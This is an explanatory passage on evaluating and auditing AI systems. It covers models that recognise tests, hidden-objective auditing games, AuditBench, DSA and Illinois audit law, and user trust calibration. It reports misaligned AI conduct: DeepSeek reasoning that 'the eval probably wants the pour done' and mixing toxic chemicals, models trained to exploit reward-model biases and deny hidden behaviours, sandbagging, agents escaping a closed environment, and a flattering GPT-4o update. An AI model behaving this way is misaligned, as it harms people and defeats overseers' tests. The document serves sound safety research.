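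Donnelly and colleagues cite two sets of experiments with different results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about tests into open models' reasoning, or removed them, and saw at most small changes in the answers. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that similar edits did change how often models acted covertly. The effect may depend on the behaviour as well as the model. Removing a remark also leaves in place any awareness of the test that the model did not put into words.

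### What a robot benchmark adds

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured awareness in tasks where mistakes could injure people. In each of its eleven tasks, following an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. For example, a robot is told to put a knife away when the only free space is a child's toy box. Six models attempted each task ten times in each of six settings, which ranged from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator pressed it to go ahead.

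DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested and in 39% of the others. The results for each setting suggest that this gap has a different explanation from Anthropic's similar but stronger result.

| Setting | Episodes in which DeepSeek's reasoning suspected a test | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 61% | 2% |
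| Chat as the robot | 43% | 1% |
| Picture of the scene | 33% | 21% |
| Written plan of robot commands | 57% | 49% |
| Step-by-step control, from text | 9% | 48% |
| Step-by-step control, simulated arm | 29% | 80% |

The model suspected a test most often in chat about an imagined robot, where it was almost always safe anyway. Even if suspicion had no effect within any setting, the different mix of settings would produce unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without it. That accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 15-point difference, and differences between the tasks may account for some of the rest. Alt concludes that awareness does not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

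The setting mattered much more. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 2 of 110 episodes in chat about an imagined robot, but in 88 of 110 with the simulated arm. The other open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, also became much less safe, while the three models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed no clear change. A company that tested DeepSeek in chat and then connected it to a robot would be badly misled about its safety, even if the model never suspected it was being tested.

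A language model judged the chat answers, whereas the simulator recorded what the arm did, so the two ends of the scale were measured differently. Eleven tasks are also too few to give a precise rate for any one model. But neither limit seems likely to explain a rise from 2% to 80%. For DeepSeek at least, testing in the wrong conditions had a larger effect than any recognition of the test.

### Which way behaviour changes

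People usually worry that models behave better under test than in use, as Volkswagen's cars did. Garg and colleagues' results fit that worry, but Nayan and colleagues' are harder to interpret. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% with a note that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% with a note that the situation was real. If a model is at least as careful when the stakes appear real, its test results may be a fair guide to its behaviour in use, or even slightly pessimistic.

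Nayan and colleagues' results don't support treating safety scores as optimistic upper bounds in general, though their paper describes them that way. Of the 140 combinations of model and note that they compared, only 21 showed a statistically significant change, and the changes went both ways. Telling one model, Qwen2-7B, that a request was hypothetical raised its compliance by 30 points.

The researchers also checked whether six measures related to awareness were correlated across models. Only one of the 15 pairs showed a significant correlation, which was reassuring because the models that were best at recognising tests changed their answers least when the researchers reworded the situation. A high recognition score is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves differently under test.

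Experiments that alter models' internal workings have also produced conflicting results. Feng and colleagues made QwQ-32B refuse less by suppressing its awareness of tests. Nayan and colleagues found the reverse when they adjusted a Llama model in a similar way. Pushing the model towards treating a conversation as a test raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 7.5 points.

One possible reason is that a model may recognise a test but misjudge what the tester wants. In one of Alt's tasks, following the robot's instructions meant mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid, which releases poisonous chlorine gas. In its reasoning, DeepSeek identified the danger, recognised that the scenario was a simulated test, and considered that refusing might be correct. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and mixed the chemicals.

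Li and colleagues point out that a model could also behave badly because it recognises that a simulation has no real consequences. In tests of ability, a model might deliberately do poorly to hide a dangerous skill, or exploit its knowledge of the test to score better than it deserves. Awareness of being tested could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

Announcing a safety test tends to make models more cautious, with average increases ranging from a few points to about 14 in these experiments. It is much less clear how behaviour changes when a model recognises a test that wasn't announced. Most models in *Value Leakage* mentioned tests too rarely for a useful comparison.

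### Realistic tests

The most obvious remedy is to make tests resemble real use. Alt found that models often suspected a test if they met the hazard immediately, so he put ordinary tasks before it, as in a working day. He also worded the instructions as a busy colleague or relative might. DeepSeek's reasoning still showed suspicion of a test in 39% of the hazardous episodes. Researchers may have to keep improving their tests to keep up with better models.

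Testers can also measure the gap instead of trying to remove it. Nayan and colleagues recommend giving a model the same request in a test-like form and in an ordinary one, and publishing the difference along with the score. They suggest including harmless requests as a check, since a difference on those may come from the testing method. As with the European limit for diesel cars, publishing the difference would let people decide how much they can accept. However, it would cover only the two versions the testers wrote, neither of which is real use.

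Realistic tests can also be dangerous. A tester who wants to know whether an agent will attack a company's computers can't let it loose on a real company, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The more harm a behaviour could do, the stronger the reasons for testing it in an artificial setting.

### Studying what happens inside a model

Even if a model doesn't mention that it has recognised a test, the numbers it computes internally might show that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple formula using these numbers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models it examined, with scores above 0.7. But a difference between two groups of prompts does not show whether the model recognised any particular prompt as a test, and researchers rarely have a correct answer to check this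 against.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to discuss tests in its reasoning. The model almost never used the symbol when they told it that it was not in a test, which suggests that the symbol tracked something like awareness of being tested. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal numbers, using three families of methods that used no information about what the symbol meant.

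None of the methods worked reliably. The best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and all three were close to guessing on one set. The task should have been fairly easy, since the model relied on obvious clues. It may also have differed from the cases that matter most, because the model used the symbol on more than 99% of some exam-style questions but on at most 5% of the harmful requests in two standard safety tests. These results come from one trained model, so the methods might work on others, but developers can't yet use them to certify that a model did not recognise a test.

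A developer could instead suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and then run the test. But Feng and colleagues found that this also made the model less likely to refuse, so the test would measure a different model from the one people use. All these methods also require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies often don't give to outsiders.

### Measuring real use

Portable equipment could show that Volkswagen's cars emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory because emissions can be measured the same way in both places. No instrument can measure whether an AI's answer in real use was wrong or harmful, so a person or another model must judge each one, often without knowing what the user did next.

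Developers can use past conversations to study a model before they release it. Li and colleagues describe a method from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), who replace the last reply in a real conversation with one written by the new model. This keeps the user's own words and covers requests that a tester might never think of. But earlier replies by other models remain in the conversation. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages instead of one, how much the conversation seemed like a test still depended on which model had written the original replies.

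The method suits chat better than agents. If a new agent searches a database for something the old one never looked for, the old record does not contain the result. The developer must then invent the result, which makes the test artificial again, or let the agent use the real database, where it could do damage. Past conversations also show how people used an earlier model, and people may use a more capable one for different work.

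Monitoring after release avoids these problems because it measures the actual model with its actual users. It also provides far more cases than any laboratory test, so it can reveal rare failures, but users encounter those failures before the developer does. The developer holds most of the data and can't publish private conversations for others to check.

Companies can reduce harm by releasing a model to a few users first, but even a trial with real users can miss a problem that nobody is measuring, as happened when OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update.

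## What audits can and cannot establish

An auditor can examine a developer's private records in confidence, including users' conversations and failed tests, and publish a conclusion. But outsiders have to trust the auditor, whom the developer usually chooses and pays. Economists have measured how much this arrangement distorts audit results in one industry.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to undergo an annual audit. Private auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's air and waste water, and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories hired and paid their own auditors, and could buy a report for as little as $200. Taking the measurements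 cost more than that, so some auditors presumably made up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About half kept the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the rest:

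- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, nearly twice what other factories reported paying.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings.

Checking only 20% of readings still makes it risky for an auditor to invent several. If an auditor invented ten, there is about an 89% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10).

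Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for airborne particles. Most readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of factories exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Firms that audited factories under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

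These results also show roughly how reliable a clean report was. Under the old system, about 56% of readings were actually within the limit, but auditors reported about 85% as within it. If they never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, a clean report was right only about two-thirds of the time. Someone who assumed every factory complied would have been right 56% of the time, so the audit added very little. Under the new system, a clean report would have been right about 92% of the time.

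Factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. The factories had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had disconnected the electricity or water of about 10% of them in the year before the study. This supports Knowles and Richards' view that auditors need the backing of an authority that can punish.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. A factory could have added a bribe to the higher fee if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who hoped to be rehired would still have had a reason to be lenient. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could have run its filters properly only on the day of the visit, much as Volkswagen's cars ran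 cleanly only in the laboratory.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act uses the older model, in which companies hire their own auditors. It applies to online platforms, but only those with more than 45 million monthly users need an outside audit, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. These platforms must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with the Act. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the audit report must recommend changes.

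Nineteen companies published the first DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of them disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Such benchmarks are hard to avoid when a law is vague. If it requires a platform to handle complaints in good time, for example, somebody has to decide how many days that allows. But an auditor who accepts the platform's answer is partly checking the company against a standard it set for itself.

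Auditors sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, which included 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG, which sells audits itself, reports that the rules on content moderation drew more negative opinions than any others.

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was more critical than most auditors, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X did this instead of working to implement FTI's recommendations. This is only one case, and companies change auditors for many reasons, but a factory in the Gujarat experiment could not have replaced its auditor.

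In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act. It had opened its investigation two years earlier, before any auditor had published a report. The audits may have helped the Commission, but it found reason to investigate without them.

### Why audit the organisation as well as the model

No comparable system exists yet for AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which auditors with access to confidential information would check developers' safety and security claims, and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and has founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Some of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems,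 so they also have an interest in the proposal.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can be right about a model and still wrong about the danger the company poses. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

A developer has many models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, and an auditor might examine only the best-behaved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so even a perfect audit of the public version of ChatGPT would have missed that danger.

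An AI system can change after an audit even if the model stays the same, because the company may give it a new tool, relax a filter or rewrite its standing instructions.

Responses and actions that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. A model may refuse a harmful request made in one conversation but help with it when the request is split across several, or when software links many of its actions together.

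Finally, a company may build good safeguards into its product but fail to secure the model against theft. Anyone who steals the numbers that make up the model can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

Auditors would look at a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use can show whether the company has trained a model it did not disclose. Interviews can reveal whether staff follow the written safety policy or routinely ignore it when a release is late.

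### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor can see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit report know how much to rely on it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Can find obvious problems, but relies heavily on what the company says |
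| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months | Samples of training and test records, records of decisions, interviews across departments, models with their safeguards removed | Can find carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | Can find most concealment, including large training runs that the company did not disclose |
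| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, inspections of hardware, unannounced visits, several separate audit teams | Can find deliberate deception even by a determined, well-funded company |

At the first level, AAL-1, an auditor might find no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but the company may have tested other versions that did worse. At the second level, AAL-2, she could repeat some of the company's own tests, check whether it left out bad results, and confirm that it followed its own rules for releasing the model.

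An AAL-2 auditor could tell the public whether OpenAI had released earlier models that did as badly in internal tests as GPT-6.1 Astra, but she would still be assuming that the records she sampled were typical and that the company was not actively deceiving her.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level that existing audits had reached. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first audits at that level. Most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying customer, and they examined models much more often than they examined companies. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible and would need substantial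 investment.

By rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers could probably afford this, but finding suitable auditors may be harder because few people have the expertise and many of them own shares in AI companies.

The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Rules for accountants commonly treat an auditor's independence as at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues want developers to stop paying their auditors directly, but they haven't settled on a replacement.

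An audit also goes out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular version of the model, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. That would make audits more accurate but less convenient, since a company that updates its product every week might seldom have a valid certificate covering the whole product.

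Even at AAL-4, auditors could miss methods of evasion that nobody had thought of. Proving that a company told the truth about its tests also doesn't prove that the tests were good enough.

### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors who examine a model have a more basic problem, because nobody knows in advance what they should find. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic designed an experiment, which they called an auditing game, where the correct finding was known in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) briefly describes the experiment.

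When developers train a language model, they often use a second program, called a reward model, to score its answers. A reward model can have biases, such as giving slightly higher scores to answers that end with a compliment. One team deliberately trained a language model to exploit such biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, who did not know about the objective, then tried to find out what was wrong. They could question the model, study its internal workings and search its training data, among other methods.

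Several teams found the hidden objective and the particular biases the model was exploiting. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed. This suggests that an auditor who can only question a model may miss a serious problem that she could find with more access. But the game involved one model and a few teams, so it is weak evidence about how often that would happen.

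In a larger experiment, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026, *AuditBench*) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. They then had an automated auditor, another AI system, investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The auditor could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if any was right.

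The automated auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the target model. It used another model to write many different openings for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the numbers computed inside the target were less successful overall, and one of them, meant to make models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

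These results contradict the auditing game less than they seem to. The tools for looking inside the models did not include access to their training data, which had mattered most in the game. The automated auditor also tended to misuse its tools or misread their output, so a skilled person might have learned more from them. The best tool needed no inside access, but it did need a way to send the model raw text. A company that offers the public only a chat window would have to arrange that access for auditors.

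Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. With the best tool, the automated auditor exposed more than 80% of hidden behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions. It did much worse with models that had learned them from examples, especially after stronger training against confessing. Developers don't choose how an accidental flaw arises, so they can't assume it will be easy to find.

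A clean result should therefore reassure people only partly. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden flaw and an audit finds 58% of these flaws, without raising false alarms. A clean audit then lowers the chance that a model has a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. Repeating the audit might help less than one would expect, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. In ordinary conversation, the automated auditor identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts and another in only 17.

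The assumption about false alarms is generous, since every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the auditor had ten guesses. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and nine wrong accusations would harm her reputation. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that such audits take a lot of researchers' time, and that it is hard to show they have caught everything. The models may also recognise that they are being tested, which auditors, like developers, have to allow for.

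### What laws and pledges require

Illinois's SB 315 is the clearest American requirement for an audit of frontier developers. It passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

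The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must provide whatever material the auditor reasonably needs, which Wilson Sonsini says includes unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. That access could support an audit closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, depending on what counts as reasonable.

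The developer pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that payment can't depend on the result and that the auditor can have no other financial interest in the company. These rules would stop a developer from paying extra for a good report. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system.

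John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then added rules about who could be an auditor, and Curran became one of the bill's sponsors. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, still objected to how much the bill left to private auditors' judgement. The objection has some merit despite TechNet's obvious interest, because people have not agreed on how safe a frontier model should be.

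The law partly avoids this question by requiring each developer to write and publish its own safety framework. An auditor can then check whether the company did what it promised. A developer that promises very little might pass more easily than one that promises more, although it must still cover the subjects listed in the law, such as cybersecurity and the risk of catastrophe. Breaking the law can lead to civil penalties, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the law gives private individuals no right to sue. Somebody harmed by a model could not use this law to bring a claim against the developer like the one Jake Moffatt brought against Air Canada before a tribunal.

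California and New York's earlier frontier AI laws did not require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July. In September California added two laws about outside checks, AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors where people could report misconduct, and SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Proposals like these address a weakness of the Illinois approach, which also needs somebody to check the auditors.

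The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require an annual audit like the one for online platforms. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice agree to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and normally select these evaluators themselves. Although the code is voluntary, the European Commission can carry out its own evaluations and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

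In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The only risk to a company from a bad audit report would be embarrassment if the public found out.

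Anthropic went further that month by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see decisions as people made them, while an annual visitor would have to reconstruct them from documents. But Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Evaluators would also be there at the company's invitation, and Anthropic has dropped a voluntary promise before.

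### Whether audits become a ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often reassure people without telling them much. Auditors usually inspect an organisation's system for controlling its work, rather than the work that matters to the public, because the system leaves documents they can check. Organisations then learn to produce the right documents, which may take effort away from the work itself. When an audited organisation fails, people usually respond by demanding more audits.

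Gujarat's old system fits this description well. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed most reports only as a formality. Yet factories kept commissioning reports and auditors kept filing them.

The Illinois law could end up the same way. A developer might keep excellent records of its risk assessments, and an auditor might correctly confirm that it had followed every procedure, even though the assessments were poor. An audit that only checked whether OpenAI had run its standard tests would have found nothing wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update.

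Gujarat's improved audits are the best reply to Power. The same kinds of auditor, measuring the same pollutants, reported much more honestly once factories could no longer choose them and engineers repeated their readings. Audits can become a ritual, but whether they do depends partly on their design. The repeat readings also answer Power's complaint that auditors check paperwork instead of the work itself, because the engineers measured the pollution directly.

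Parts of an AI audit could be checked in a similar way. A regulator could assign auditors at random and have a second team rerun a fifth of their tests. It could also include a model with a planted flaw in the auditors' ordinary work and see how many of them found it. The regulator could then tell if one auditor misses most of the flaws that another finds, even without agreement on how safe a model should be.

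The reply is weaker when auditors judge how well a company makes decisions or whether its staff feel able to raise concerns. Brundage and colleagues have good reason to include these matters, because both affect risks that tests of a model can't reveal. But if two auditors disagreed about a company's safety culture, they would have no equivalent of a pollution reading to settle the dispute.

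## Whether people can tell when an AI system will fail

Even a thorough audit describes how a system behaves in general, so a user still has to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Airline passengers rarely face this problem, because the airline watches the weather and cancels dangerous flights. Social trust in AI is well placed only if people's expectations match how the system behaves, or if someone they depend on monitors the system for them.

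If an AI tax assistant makes mistakes only about foreign income, a user who knows this can take those questions to an accountant and use the assistant for the rest. Anyone else must check every answer or accept the mistakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents a theory in which a system's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether users can find its weak spots. "Jagged" describes a model that answers one question well and fails on another that looks very similar.

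### What people infer from one answer

People often judge what a language model can do from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how they do this. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

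For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. The model predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

Inferring one ability from another works well with people, since someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and a weaker one that can do only arithmetic. Suppose a student has 50 arithmetic questions and 25 of each kind of calculus. She would give the weaker model only the arithmetic questions and get 50 right answers. She would trust the stronger model with all 100, assuming it can do single-variable calculus too, and get 75 right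 answers and 25 wrong ones. If a wrong answer hurts her more than a right one helps, she would do better with the weaker model.

Real models made similar mistakes. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, kept track of players swapping positions in one football match but failed on an almost identical problem. It also correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy but misjudged which of two short stories described something clearly morally wrong.

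Vafa and colleagues then compared how eight models performed with how people would expect them to perform. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who would rely on a model only if she was 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, a very narrow range.

This reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about questions the model gets wrong, which works out to a little over 60% for both models. With 500 pairs of questions per model, the small difference could easily be due to chance. The score also doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes, and the researchers estimated people's confidence at this stage with their model of human beliefs instead of asking people again. It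 is probably more worrying that people would have put the chance of success above 60% on questions the models got wrong.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) suggests one reason. Participants expected an AI's different abilities to go together, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024) that questions people find easy are generally easier for models too. But there was no level of difficulty at which users could count on even the larger and more heavily trained models to make no mistakes. The researchers later collected dozens of examples from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also attempted questions that were too hard for them. Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence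 language models, increasingly unreliable* that users can't be left to correct the errors, because they rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers.

These studies are mostly out of date, because the models they tested are several generations old and current ones make far fewer mistakes on the same kinds of question. The way people draw conclusions about models may have changed less than the models have.

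### Tests with newer models and users

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people work with an AI system that drew diagrams, and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used the system less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, which surprised the researchers. Users may have sensibly learned that tasks easy for people can be hard for AI. They may also have missed a useful warning, and there could still be an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

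The mistakes in that experiment were in a drawing that people could check. When quality is harder to judge, people may rely more on a product's description than on its performance. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested 162 people on three tasks: generating images, writing outreach messages and making up acronyms. Their ratings of the models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance.

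A user who tries a model on a few problems from her own field learns less than she might expect about how it will do on others. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model that predicted one fact well often did badly at predicting another from the same dataset. Someone who wants to use a model for a particular prediction therefore needs to test it on that prediction. Tests of whether a model understands a concept can mislead in a similar way. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes "potemkin understanding", a term from Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) for cases in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for any person who understood it. For example, it might define "metaphor" correctly and then fail to recognise one.

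In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred a model's beliefs from some of its responses and used them to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when the researchers changed both the subject and the way they framed the decision. But a statistical program with many responses to learn from, rather than a person, made the predictions, and it predicted what a model would decide, not whether the decision would be right.

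### The confidence gap

A user who can't predict a mistake might still notice one if the model sounded less sure of its wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' wording helps people in this way. They measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for possible answers, which users don't normally see. They showed people the model's written explanation and asked how likely its answer was to be correct. Across their two main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o.

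The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. They also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use, where more answers are right.

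The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure", as they should be. But they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty.

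When the model's wording matched its internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely its answers were to be correct and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the wording was unsure when the model's internal confidence was low and confident when it was high. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the correct one, which they could have looked up outside an experiment.

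The remedy needs a model whose confidence is informative, and recent tests of the confidence that models state in words or numbers are mixed:

- In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The gap grew as questions became harder, which is when users most need a warning.
- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer ones were not always better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an error score of 0.103, where 0 is perfect, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation.
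- *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about whether the answer was right or pointed the wrong way.

Some of a model's overconfidence may be easy to reduce. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer they have given than in the same answer from a user. Models rated their confidence more accurately when their own answers were presented as the user's. The researchers tested this on questions with clear right answers, so the method may not help with an essay or a business plan.

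Even a model with fairly good discrimination, which most agents lacked on the airline tasks, must either make many errors or withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical discrimination scores for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, and gives an example of a model that must discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 37 correctly and two incorrectly, and decline the other 61. Many users would switch to a chatbot that answered everything.

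### Predicting success from ability profiles

Someone else could try to predict failures for the user. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that compares what a question demands with what a model can do. It uses 18 scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or for fields of knowledge such as natural science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

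GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings for a sample of them agreed closely with the ratings five people settled on. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales.

Unlike average accuracy, an ability score does not depend on how many hard questions a test includes. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers added many more of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

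Comparing the two profiles gives a rough forecast and a reason for it. If a question demands level 4 reasoning and the model's reasoning ability is level 2, the model will probably fail, however much it knows about the subject. For more accurate forecasts, the researchers trained a simple program on each model's results, using each question's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this program with a language model they had trained to predict success from the question's text.

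| Questions to predict | ADeLe, average for 15 models | ADeLe, GPT-4o | ADeLe, o1 | Trained language model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

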